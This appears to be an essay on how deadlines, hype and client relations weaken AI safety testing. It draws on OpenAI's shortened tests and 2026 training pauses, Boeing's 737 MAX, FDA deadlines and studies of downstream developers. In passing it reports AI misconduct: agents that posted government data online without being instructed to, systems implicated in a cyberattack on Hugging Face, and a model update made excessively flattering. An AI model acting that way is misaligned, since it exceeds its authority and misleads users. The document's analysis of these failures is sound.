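In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed a product's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Three anonymous sources said that members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the testing began.

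OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of the preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been squeezed and that this was not the best approach. The team had rehearsed the tests in the weeks before and scheduled evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The advisers due to review the results were warned that they would have little time. Employees had expected the model to pass, and the article does not report any danger that the tests missed.

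OpenAI had also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up something alarming. This fallback was a sensible precaution against time pressure, because managers can accept a bad result more easily when it doesn't force them to cancel the launch.

Outsiders continued testing GPT-4o after its launch. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of the model's risks and tests, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at first, so part of the later testing may have covered features the public could not yet use. But the company did not publish the system card until August 8, nearly three months after users got the model.

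In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Both articles summarise the same *Financial Times* report, so they are not independent evidence.

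The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A shorter test can be just as thorough if a computer can run overnight what took people a month. But automation helps little when testers still have to work out what to look for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

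OpenAI also ran some tests on unfinished versions of its models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. The company said these versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Testing early versions helps a company find problems while they are easier to fix, but it should repeat the important tests on the final version in case the last round of training changed the results.

### The pauses of 2026

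In 2026 OpenAI twice let safety work delay its research. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the standard tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and built new tests.

That month OpenAI also disclosed that its systems had been behind a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1, after further tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the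 threshold.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

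OpenAI announced the second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

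These pauses are evidence that frontier developers sometimes let a schedule slip. The first lasted two weeks, a serious interruption for a company that releases a new model every few months. OpenAI also took on a continuing demand for computing power, estimating that its expanded monitoring system needs about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. A written rule seems to have mattered, since OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the critical threshold, according to Fortune.

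But both pauses came after something had gone wrong. Before the summer, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest but not every run in which a model could use tools, although it knew how to monitor more. The attack on Hugging Face made the benefit of broader monitoring visible, much as crashes and poisonings did for safety measures in older industries. The pauses therefore show that a serious incident can overcome time pressure, but not that the pressure is weak when there hasn't been a recent incident.

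Anthropic did not join OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevent the behavior that would make such a pause necessary. If that is right, OpenAI paused to do work that Anthropic had done earlier. But a company under pressure would make the same argument even if it were false, and outsiders could not check it.

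OpenAI is now giving outside assessors more time. In November 2026 it announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would study its models and safeguards on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. This is a big improvement on the few days that testers described in 2025, but Deng and colleagues warn that such work is not truly independent when the company chooses the assessments and controls the terms.

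A week later, more than two dozen sources described disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

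The report shows that the pressure to release these models will be strong, because the companies have already paid to train them and earn nothing from customers until they release them. It doesn't show that deadlines overrode the employees' doubts, since the companies had not released the models. Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so holding one back solves only part of the problem.

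### Deadlines in aviation and drug approval

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of schedule pressure in an industry with strict safety rules. In 2011 a major customer, American Airlines, was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Boeing's rival Airbus. Boeing responded by putting new engines on its existing 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

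A US House committee found in a September 2020 report that financial pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule, and that managers had kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Boeing also postponed a repair to suit its schedule. In 2017 it discovered that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two sensors gave conflicting readings did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020, in a software update for a later version of the plane.

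Boeing also had a financial reason, apart from the deadline, to play down the new software. It had promised airlines that their 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the new model, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the training was required. In July 2024, as the Center for AI Policy recounts, Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud for withholding information from regulators. A judge later rejected the plea deal, and prosecutors dropped the charge under a new settlement.

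Boeing lost money by rushing the 737 MAX. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion. A second sensor and another year of work would have cost far less. Because Boeing bore much of the cost itself, externalities alone can't easily explain the rush.

A study of drug approvals comes closer to measuring what a deadline does. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on each application within a set time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious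 warning.

Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. The deadline also might not be the cause, because a drug with worrying side effects could both take longer to review and cause more problems later. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. They suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

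The deadline seems to have affected the reviewers' decisions even though they had no product to sell and no bonus for beating a rival. But the delays that the law was meant to shorten also harmed patients who were waiting for useful drugs, so the sensible lesson is to keep the deadline and let reviewers extend it when a serious question remains open.

### Releasing early to find faults

Companies defend fast releases by saying real use reveals faults sooner than any test. OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually so that the company and society can learn from each one.

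Releasing a chatbot can expose rare faults that testing would probably miss. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A team that tests 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of seeing that answer. If the public holds 10 million conversations a day, it appears about ten times on the first day. No realistic amount of extra testing would match that. Similarly, in July 2026, internal use at OpenAI exposed failures that its tests had missed.

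But a fault that appears is not necessarily one that the company notices, and people suffer the harm until someone fixes it. The expected harm from a fault after release is

r × (d + f) × L

where r is the number of harmful events per day, d the days until the company notices, f the days it then needs for a fix and L the loss per event. Suppose an update makes the retailer's refund agent wrongly refuse 50 requests a day, at $60 each. Angry shoppers complain, so the retailer notices in three days and needs four more to fix the fault. The harm is 50 × 7 × $60, or $21,000, and the retailer can pay the shoppers back. Now suppose the fault affects only people who write poor English, and most of them give up without complaining. If the retailer needs 200 days to notice, the harm is $612,000, about 29 times as much.

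Early release therefore works well for faults that users see at once and the company can reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users mocked it publicly, and the company began to withdraw it within days. Their complaints partly repeated what some of OpenAI's own testers had said before the launch, that the model felt slightly off. The company had released it anyway because its other tests looked good.

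The argument is weaker when harm builds up in private. A 16-year-old who died in April 2025 had been talking to ChatGPT for months, and nobody outside those conversations saw what was going wrong. His parents' lawsuit blames the rushed testing of GPT-4o, among other things.

Releasing a product early and fixing it later fails when the first event is already a disaster. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first, before the fix was ready. An AI model that helps someone attack a hospital could do irreversible harm just as quickly, and the patients, unlike people who choose to try a new chatbot, never agreed to the risk. If a developer has let people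 download the model, it can't withdraw the copies, so there is no limit on how long a complete fix could take.

A gradual release keeps much of the benefit of a public launch with less of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both give some models to selected partners first, according to Axios. If 1,000 partners each hold 100 conversations a day, they will encounter a fault that occurs once in a million conversations about every ten days. The company can watch these partners closely and cut off access when something goes wrong. But a gradual release takes longer than a public launch, so a manager with a fixed date may shorten it.

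Limiting access to a model does not protect against harm it causes while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now. A required check at this stage would come before anyone has announced a launch, when a delay is still relatively easy to accept. But training runs also have schedules, and the check will protect people only if whoever reviews the documents can stop the run.

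## Hype

What managers, investors and clients believe AI can do partly determines how soon a company wants to launch a product and how much it spends on checks first. Hype, meaning public claims that go beyond the evidence, can distort those beliefs. Critics often blame hype for weak safety work in AI, though an exaggerated claim does not necessarily make a product less safe, and some claims about AI that sounded exaggerated have come true.

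### Hype, optimism, advertising and fraud

*Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) defines hype in science as an inappropriate exaggeration of benefits. Hype need not be deliberate or even strictly false. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that a stem cell experiment had "stunned" Stanford researchers by helping a stroke patient walk. The article noted that the trial had only 18 patients and could test only the treatment's safety, but many readers would still have concluded that the treatment worked. The coverage also stressed that the treatment was safe, although six patients suffered serious adverse effects.

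Every prediction goes beyond existing evidence, including a justifiably optimistic one. Unlike hype, justified optimism gives people what they need to judge the prediction, such as how often the technology has failed so far. Intemann argues that calling something an exaggeration therefore always involves a judgment about what the audience needs. For example, an investor investing for ten years may want a bold forecast, while a hospital that will use the product next week needs to know its failure rate.

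Advertising often consists of vague praise, such as "the smartest assistant yet". American law calls this puffery and mostly tolerates it, because sensible buyers don't rely on it. Fraud means knowingly making false claims to get money, as the blood-testing company Theranos did when it lied about what its machines could do. Specific claims that mislead buyers can also be illegal, even if the seller believes them.

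*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, which nobody can check now. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise this vague can keep attracting investment after many disappointments.

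### How hype could weaken safety

Hype could reduce safety work in several ways, each of which depends on different assumptions:

| Possible effect of hype | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Investors reward impressive demonstrations | Investors can't see how reliable a product is, and the staff who build demonstrations would otherwise make products safer |
| Capability work brings more pay and status | Researchers follow the rewards, and exaggerated claims rather than real profits cause the difference |
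| Fear of missing out sets deadlines | Exaggerated claims cause the fear, and managers cut checks to meet the date |
| Suppliers overstate reliability | Buyers believe the claim and skip a test that would have found the fault |

Hype can also increase safety spending, because it brings in money. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million of its $100 million budget on safety. If hype then doubles the budget and safety's share falls from 10% to 6%, safety spending still rises to $12 million. But if the start-up uses the new money to reach three times as many customers, it spends 60% less on safety per customer.

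### Demonstrations and pay

In May 2024 the broadcaster CNBC published interviews with AI specialists at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several start-ups. According to The Decoder's *AI specialists frustrated with intense market pressure and "AI hype"*, a software engineer at a large internet company said that teams built demonstrations for managers and investors in a few weeks and never touched them again. Someone at Microsoft said that many tasks served only to generate hype, and that teams chose slower, more expensive language models over simpler solutions. An Amazon engineer described writing thousands of lines of untested code for AI features. Amazon replied that this was one employee's opinion and did not represent everyone's experience.

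A demonstration that nobody uses again can't hurt a customer, but it wastes money. It weakens safety only if its builders would otherwise have been testing something that people use. The Amazon engineer's account is more worrying because faulty code led to middle-of-the-night phone calls to fix AI software. But the interviewees also blamed the race to keep up with competitors, which would exist even without exaggeration. The interviews are now more than two years old, and accounts from a handful of frustrated employees can't show how common the problem was.

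The evidence on pay and status is even thinner. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, while a year later OpenAI advertised a safety researcher job at up to $445,000 a year. This comparison is unfair because the first figure is for a few star researchers and the second is for an ordinary opening. A fair test would compare the pay of equally skilled people in safety and capability work. Even if safety researchers earned less, hype might not be the cause, because companies will pay a lot for someone who improves their product even if they advertise it honestly.

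Newer research has not filled these gaps, since few of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed cover generative AI, which produces text and images. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) notes that research on AI ethics has neglected what happens inside organisations while they develop products. It also discusses "ethics washing", in which a company's public statements about ethics differ from what it does. This is hype about safety, and it could be especially harmful if it persuades regulators or clients that somebody has already dealt with a risk.

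### Fear of missing out

*Making Sense of AI Limitations* (Übellacker, 2025) reports what seven experts saw while introducing AI into organisations, some as consultants. One said that companies without even a prototype feel stress when a competitor publicly shows a working use of AI. Investors and advisers then ask what the company is doing about AI and how it plans to use it. Another expert described a shift from caution to a fear that competitors would act first.

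The study describes the pressure vividly but can't show how widespread it is. Its seven participants were all men aged 23 to 39 in Germany, Austria or the Netherlands, and four came from an online community of language model enthusiasts. Most of the detail about competitors seems to come from one interview. The pressure was also to have a plan, which is different from pressure to skip checks. Some organisations adopted extensive AI policies or banned AI, and one participant described a review process that rejected many ideas because of their risks or poor business case.

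In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), one participant called the excitement "AI fever", and a product manager said "it's evolve or die". Participants felt growing pressure to use generative AI, but their employers gave them too little guidance on using it properly. Such guidance is a cheap part of risk management, so the lack of it suggests that enthusiastic companies sometimes adopt AI before taking even basic precautions.

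Nadja Schaetz and Anna Schjøtt Hansen observed how hype works in an Associated Press project to help local newsrooms use AI. In *Q&A with Nadja Schaetz*, Schaetz said that small newsrooms could justify giving staff time to an experiment only if someone first described what AI might do for them. These expectations got projects started but created pressure once the work was under way. AI was supposed to save journalists time, but people had to check its work at several stages. Developers kept suggesting that such problems would disappear over time.

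When a product is supposed to automate work, every human check looks like a sign that the product has failed, which gives managers a reason to remove the check. At the newsrooms, the professional duty to be accurate countered that pressure. A retailer that expected its refund agent to replace clerks may have no similar tradition to protect the remaining clerk.

Pressure to start an AI project doesn't always become pressure to release it, and many rushed projects never reach the public. Fortune (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 respondents in which the average company had abandoned 46% of its AI trial projects before putting them to use. Some companies may have discovered a danger in time, while others probably found the product useless or too expensive.

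### Overstated reliability and false claims

Exaggeration does the most obvious damage when a supplier understates how often its product fails. Suppose a supplier tells a retailer that its refund agent makes mistakes in only 0.5% of cases, so the retailer sees no need for a clerk. If the true rate is 2%, the retailer loses four times as much as it will tolerate. The retailer could have found the true rate by testing the agent on old cases, so the damage depends on it trusting the supplier's figure.

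American regulators have acted against claims of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, accused Evolv Technologies in 2024 of overstating how well its AI scanners detected weapons at school entrances. According to the FTC's complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school made the scanners more sensitive, half the alarms were false. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

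Other companies have made claims about their AI instead of testing it. The FTC said that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general writing. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

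In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service that supposedly used AI. An average payment of $310,000 per firm would hardly deter a large company that expected to earn millions from a false claim.

These cases confirm that some sellers mislead buyers about what AI products do, and the Evolv case links an alleged exaggeration to a serious injury. They don't show how many other sellers do the same, because regulators investigate only a few companies and most of these cases ended in settlements rather than trials. Most also involve small products. Enforcement works best against claims that people can check, such as an accuracy rate, and is nearly useless against predictions that AGI will transform the world.

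### Forecasts that proved too low

Blaming hype makes sense only if the claims are exaggerated, and the recent record suggests that many were not. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

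| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
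| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solution of a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd also gives an example of an accusation of hype that turned out badly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a forecast about AI's progress in mathematics that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

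There are reasons not to read too much into this record. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so he had a stake in the result. Forecasters did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output yet. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue.

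A forecast made without good grounds can be hype even if it comes true. But when company leaders are repeatedly about right, the most likely explanation is that they know something useful about their own technology. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss their claims about capability as marketing, though each claim still needs checking.

Underestimating AI can also weaken safety, because people prepare for dangers too late. The largest forecasting error Epoch AI found was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where forecasters expected AI to score 62% by the end of 2025 and it scored 82%. A company that believed the forecast would have prepared for much less capable attackers than it soon faced.

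### Capability and reliability

Most of these forecasts concern capability, or what AI can do at its best. Clients often need to know about reliability, which is how seldom it fails in everyday use. The two can differ enormously. Suppose an AI system solves a certain kind of mathematics problem in only 10% of its attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

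1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

An AI system that writes mathematical proofs is very useful to a mathematician because a computer can check each proof and discard the failures. An AI agent that handles refunds gets only one attempt at each request, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Even if it is right 98% of the time, it makes 4,000 errors a year on 200,000 requests.

Self-driving cars are a classic example of mistaking early progress for a nearly finished product. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Teslas could already steer themselves on highways, but driving safely without anyone ready to take over was a much harder problem, and the robotaxis didn't arrive in 2020.

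The tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are rapidly getting longer, which shows that it is becoming more reliable as well as more capable. But a system that fails one task in five still needs supervision in most jobs where mistakes are expensive.

If companies' claims about capability are largely true, hype explains less of the thin safety investment than critics suggest. A company that fears falling behind rivals with excellent products faces ordinary competition. Even if nobody exaggerated, capability researchers would earn high salaries because their work is valuable. Honest demonstrations would still attract investors, because they show that a system can do something once but not how often it fails.

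Overstated reliability remains a separate problem, and true stories about AI's capabilities may make it worse. A retailer that reads about AI solving a famous mathematics problem may reasonably assume it can also handle refunds. More honest advertising would therefore help most if suppliers published failure rates for the uses they sell. Toning down predictions about AI's future would help the retailer much less.

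### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Some critics count warnings about AI as hype too. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is very powerful, which may impress investors. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats fears about the end of civilisation as part of the hyped language that followed ChatGPT's release. Its examples include an open letter from March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

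Other critics worry about the effects of the warnings. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors who claim to protect humanity's future can present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. *Research as Resistance* (2025) connects investors and founders of AI companies with longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a central moral concern. It objects that such concerns drew attention while AI companies were already causing serious ethical problems.

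The suspicion that people in the AI industry warn about its dangers for their own benefit has some basis. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, and the decision brought the company a lot of publicity. It released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 Elon Musk founded xAI and signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. xAI would have benefited if its rivals had paused.

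But many people who give such warnings have little to gain from promoting AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, had no model to sell. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement that more than 1,350 employees of frontier developers signed. The signatories called for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development, although a slowdown could reduce the value of their own shares. Signing was still a fairly small sacrifice, since they did not call for an immediate slowdown. The employees who told reporters in November 2026 that unreleased models were too unsafe to release spoke anonymously, which suggests that they were not trying to advertise the models.

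A warning can also be true even if the company giving it has something to gain. Smoke alarm companies profit from warnings about fires, but the danger of fire is real. Tests are the way to find out whether a model can help someone attack a hospital, whatever its developer hopes to gain by raising the possibility.

The claim that warnings distract people from present harms is easier to test. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made participants more worried about catastrophes but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern rather than company budgets, so they leave open whether developers move money from one kind of safety work to the other.

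A better test of a company's sincerity is how much it gives up because of the danger it describes. By that test, OpenAI's costly training pauses are stronger evidence than Anthropic's legally required warning to investors about existential risk.

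## Relations with clients

Clients may make these problems worse, although they could correct many of them by refusing to pay for AI products that nobody has tested properly. A client tells the supplier its required features, budget and deadline, but may not mention safety. A supplier that raises a risk the client didn't ask about may lose the sale to one that says nothing. If the product runs on another company's model, usually neither the supplier nor the client can inspect that model, and their contracts may pass the job of checking it to whoever is next in the supply chain.

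### A refund agent from tender to incident

Suppose the retailer buys its refund agent from a software firm. The details and figures are again invented. In May the retailer invites bids for an agent that handles refunds in English and Spanish, costs less than $250,000 a year and is ready by November 1, before the holiday rush. The purchasing manager will look good if the agent is cheap and arrives on time. The manager doesn't ask how often it makes mistakes.

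One bidder has sold a similar agent before and knows that it tends to refuse shoppers who write poor English. The firm would earn $80,000 from the contract. It puts its chance of winning at 50%, or 35% if it mentions the problem, so honesty is worth 0.35 × $80,000, or $28,000. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the problem will come out later and cost it $60,000. Silence is therefore worth

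0.5 × ($80,000 − 0.1 × $60,000) = $37,000

The firm says nothing and wins. It would have had a financial reason to speak up only if it expected a scandal to cost it more than $240,000.

The developer's terms require the software firm to test the model for its own purposes. The software firm's contract makes the retailer responsible for every refund decision. Both clauses are defensible, since the developer knows nothing about refunds and the software firm doesn't run the shop, but the shoppers have signed neither contract.

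Before the launch, the retailer tests the agent on 500 old refund requests, few of them in poor English, and finds an acceptable error rate. In March the developer updates the model, and the agent starts wrongly refusing 30 requests a day, each worth $60. Refund payments fall by $1,800 a day, which the retailer's managers take as a sign that the agent is catching fraud. A consumer group uncovers the pattern after 180 days, by which time shoppers have lost $324,000.

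Three jobs could have prevented most of this loss, and nobody took them on:

| Job | Developer | Software firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on poor English | Leaves it to firms that build products | Knows about the problem but keeps quiet | Assumes the software firm did it |
| Retest after the March update | Tests the model's general abilities | Checks only that the agent still runs | Doesn't know about the update |
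| Review a sample of refusals | Can't see them | Isn't paid to do it | Thinks lower refunds mean less fraud |

The third job would have taken very little work. If 30 of the agent's 80 daily refusals were wrong, a clerk who read ten of them at random would have had a 99% chance, or 1 − (50/80)¹⁰, of finding at least one mistake.

It is unclear how often real suppliers keep quiet to save a sale. Deng and colleagues include procurement staff among the people responsible AI researchers have mostly overlooked, so there is little evidence about what buyers and sellers tell each other. There is better evidence about what suppliers do once they start building.

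### What downstream developers check

The software firm is a downstream developer, meaning it builds products on models that someone else trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 incidents from a public database of AI harms and near-harms.

Eight of the 18 interviewees relied on their model suppliers to follow good safety practice, often because of the suppliers' good reputations. Only five described looking into a model's risks before using it, and only three described working out who would use their product and what would be sensitive for them. Fourteen tested their product's safety, but the tests ranged from a few random questions to automated scoring combined with human review.

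Downstream developers would have more reason to trust a model's supplier if its documentation included the information they need. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the challenges that survey respondents agreed with most. One interviewee said that published tests often don't match a project's needs. For example, the software firm would learn almost nothing from a supplier's general safety scores about how the model handles refund requests in poor English.

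Clients can also fail to take responsibility for how they use a product. About 31% of the incidents involved people using a product irresponsibly, in ways its makers hadn't intended, or relying on it too much, as when an employer fires people solely because of an AI system's output. Survey respondents rated this concern highly, but as less important than the other seven safety concerns. Collecting users' feedback about safety was the least common of the practices they were asked about, and 13% never did it. A supplier that doesn't collect feedback after a sale is unlikely to find out that a client is misusing its product.

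One interviewee described disclaimers in product documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. A disclaimer can also be a useful warning, if the supplier has reason to think the client can act on it. For example, telling a retailer that "outputs may contain errors" doesn't help it decide how many clerks to keep.

The study probably makes downstream developers look more careful than they are. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and only 13 of them gave interviews. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' network. People who agree to talk for an hour about building AI products may well take more interest in safety than those who ignore the invitation. Many models on Hugging Face are free to download, so some interviewees may never have had a paid supplier they could question. Because the interviewees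 didn't necessarily build the systems in the incident database, the study can't show that any particular omission caused an incident.

### Responsibility split along the supply chain

Software engineers divide large systems into modules so that each team can use the others' work without knowing how it works. The software firm could not sell a refund agent without this practice, but the practice also encourages people to think of safety as a property of someone else's module.

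David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied this problem in a 2023 article on what they call "dislocated accountabilities". They interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about the questions that responsible AI guidelines ask. The engineers often felt that answering was beyond their power, skills or responsibility, and believed that some of the work belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain. The maker of a general-purpose component can say that harm depends on how people use it, while someone who uses the component can say that its maker must have checked it. Both statements are partly true, so it is hard to close this gap in responsibility by asking individuals to be more conscientious.

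Even a conscientious company may lack the information it needs. Deng and colleagues point out that model developers may not see the data of real users, while the firms that build on their models don't know how the developers designed them. A company that wants to check its AI service for bias may need sensitive data that another organisation holds. Jennifer Cobbe and two colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". The retailer's horizon ended at the software firm, so the retailer never heard about the March update.

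These studies explain why a gap can arise without anyone being dishonest, but they can't show how often it leads to harm. Few of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues cover supply chains, and interviews record what people consider their job, not what goes wrong when they don't do it.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

A client will ask its suppliers only about risks it has noticed. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks large companies mention in public. Their sample contained the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched 539 annual reports and other documents for 24 kinds of risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people then checked the result for every company and every risk.

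Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate the share among the largest 1,000 at 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%), which implies about 65% for the companies ranked 101 to 1,000. Meanwhile, the share of American companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to US census figures cited in the paper.

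The companies' choice of which risks to acknowledge suggests that self-interest matters. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Most of these can lead directly to lawsuits or losses for a company that uses AI. Almost no company mentioned developers racing at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts considered that one of the most severe risks.

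Saeri and colleagues also compared the risks companies acknowledged with the experts' views on which industries are vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Companies in more vulnerable industries were more likely to acknowledge a risk, though even in "extremely vulnerable" industries most didn't. Companies with more responsibility for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

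Like the scores for safety frameworks, these figures measure only what companies say. A company counts as acknowledging a risk even if it describes no response, so the share that acts on a given risk could be lower. It could also be higher, because some companies may manage a risk without saying so.

The sample also leaves out small businesses and companies that weren't listed on a stock exchange in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore covers many large clients but misses two of their most important suppliers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the results. They invited companies to correct errors or add missing documents, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

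### Clients who ask for safety

Some clients get suppliers to take more care. Deng and colleagues report that in several studies, teams became more willing to invest in responsible AI once customers showed a concrete interest in it. Managers who doubt that safety pays off in the long run can still see that it helps win a sale this quarter. The review's main example is explainability, or showing people why an AI system reached a decision. The review cites two studies in which explainability work gained support inside companies after customer demand for it became visible.

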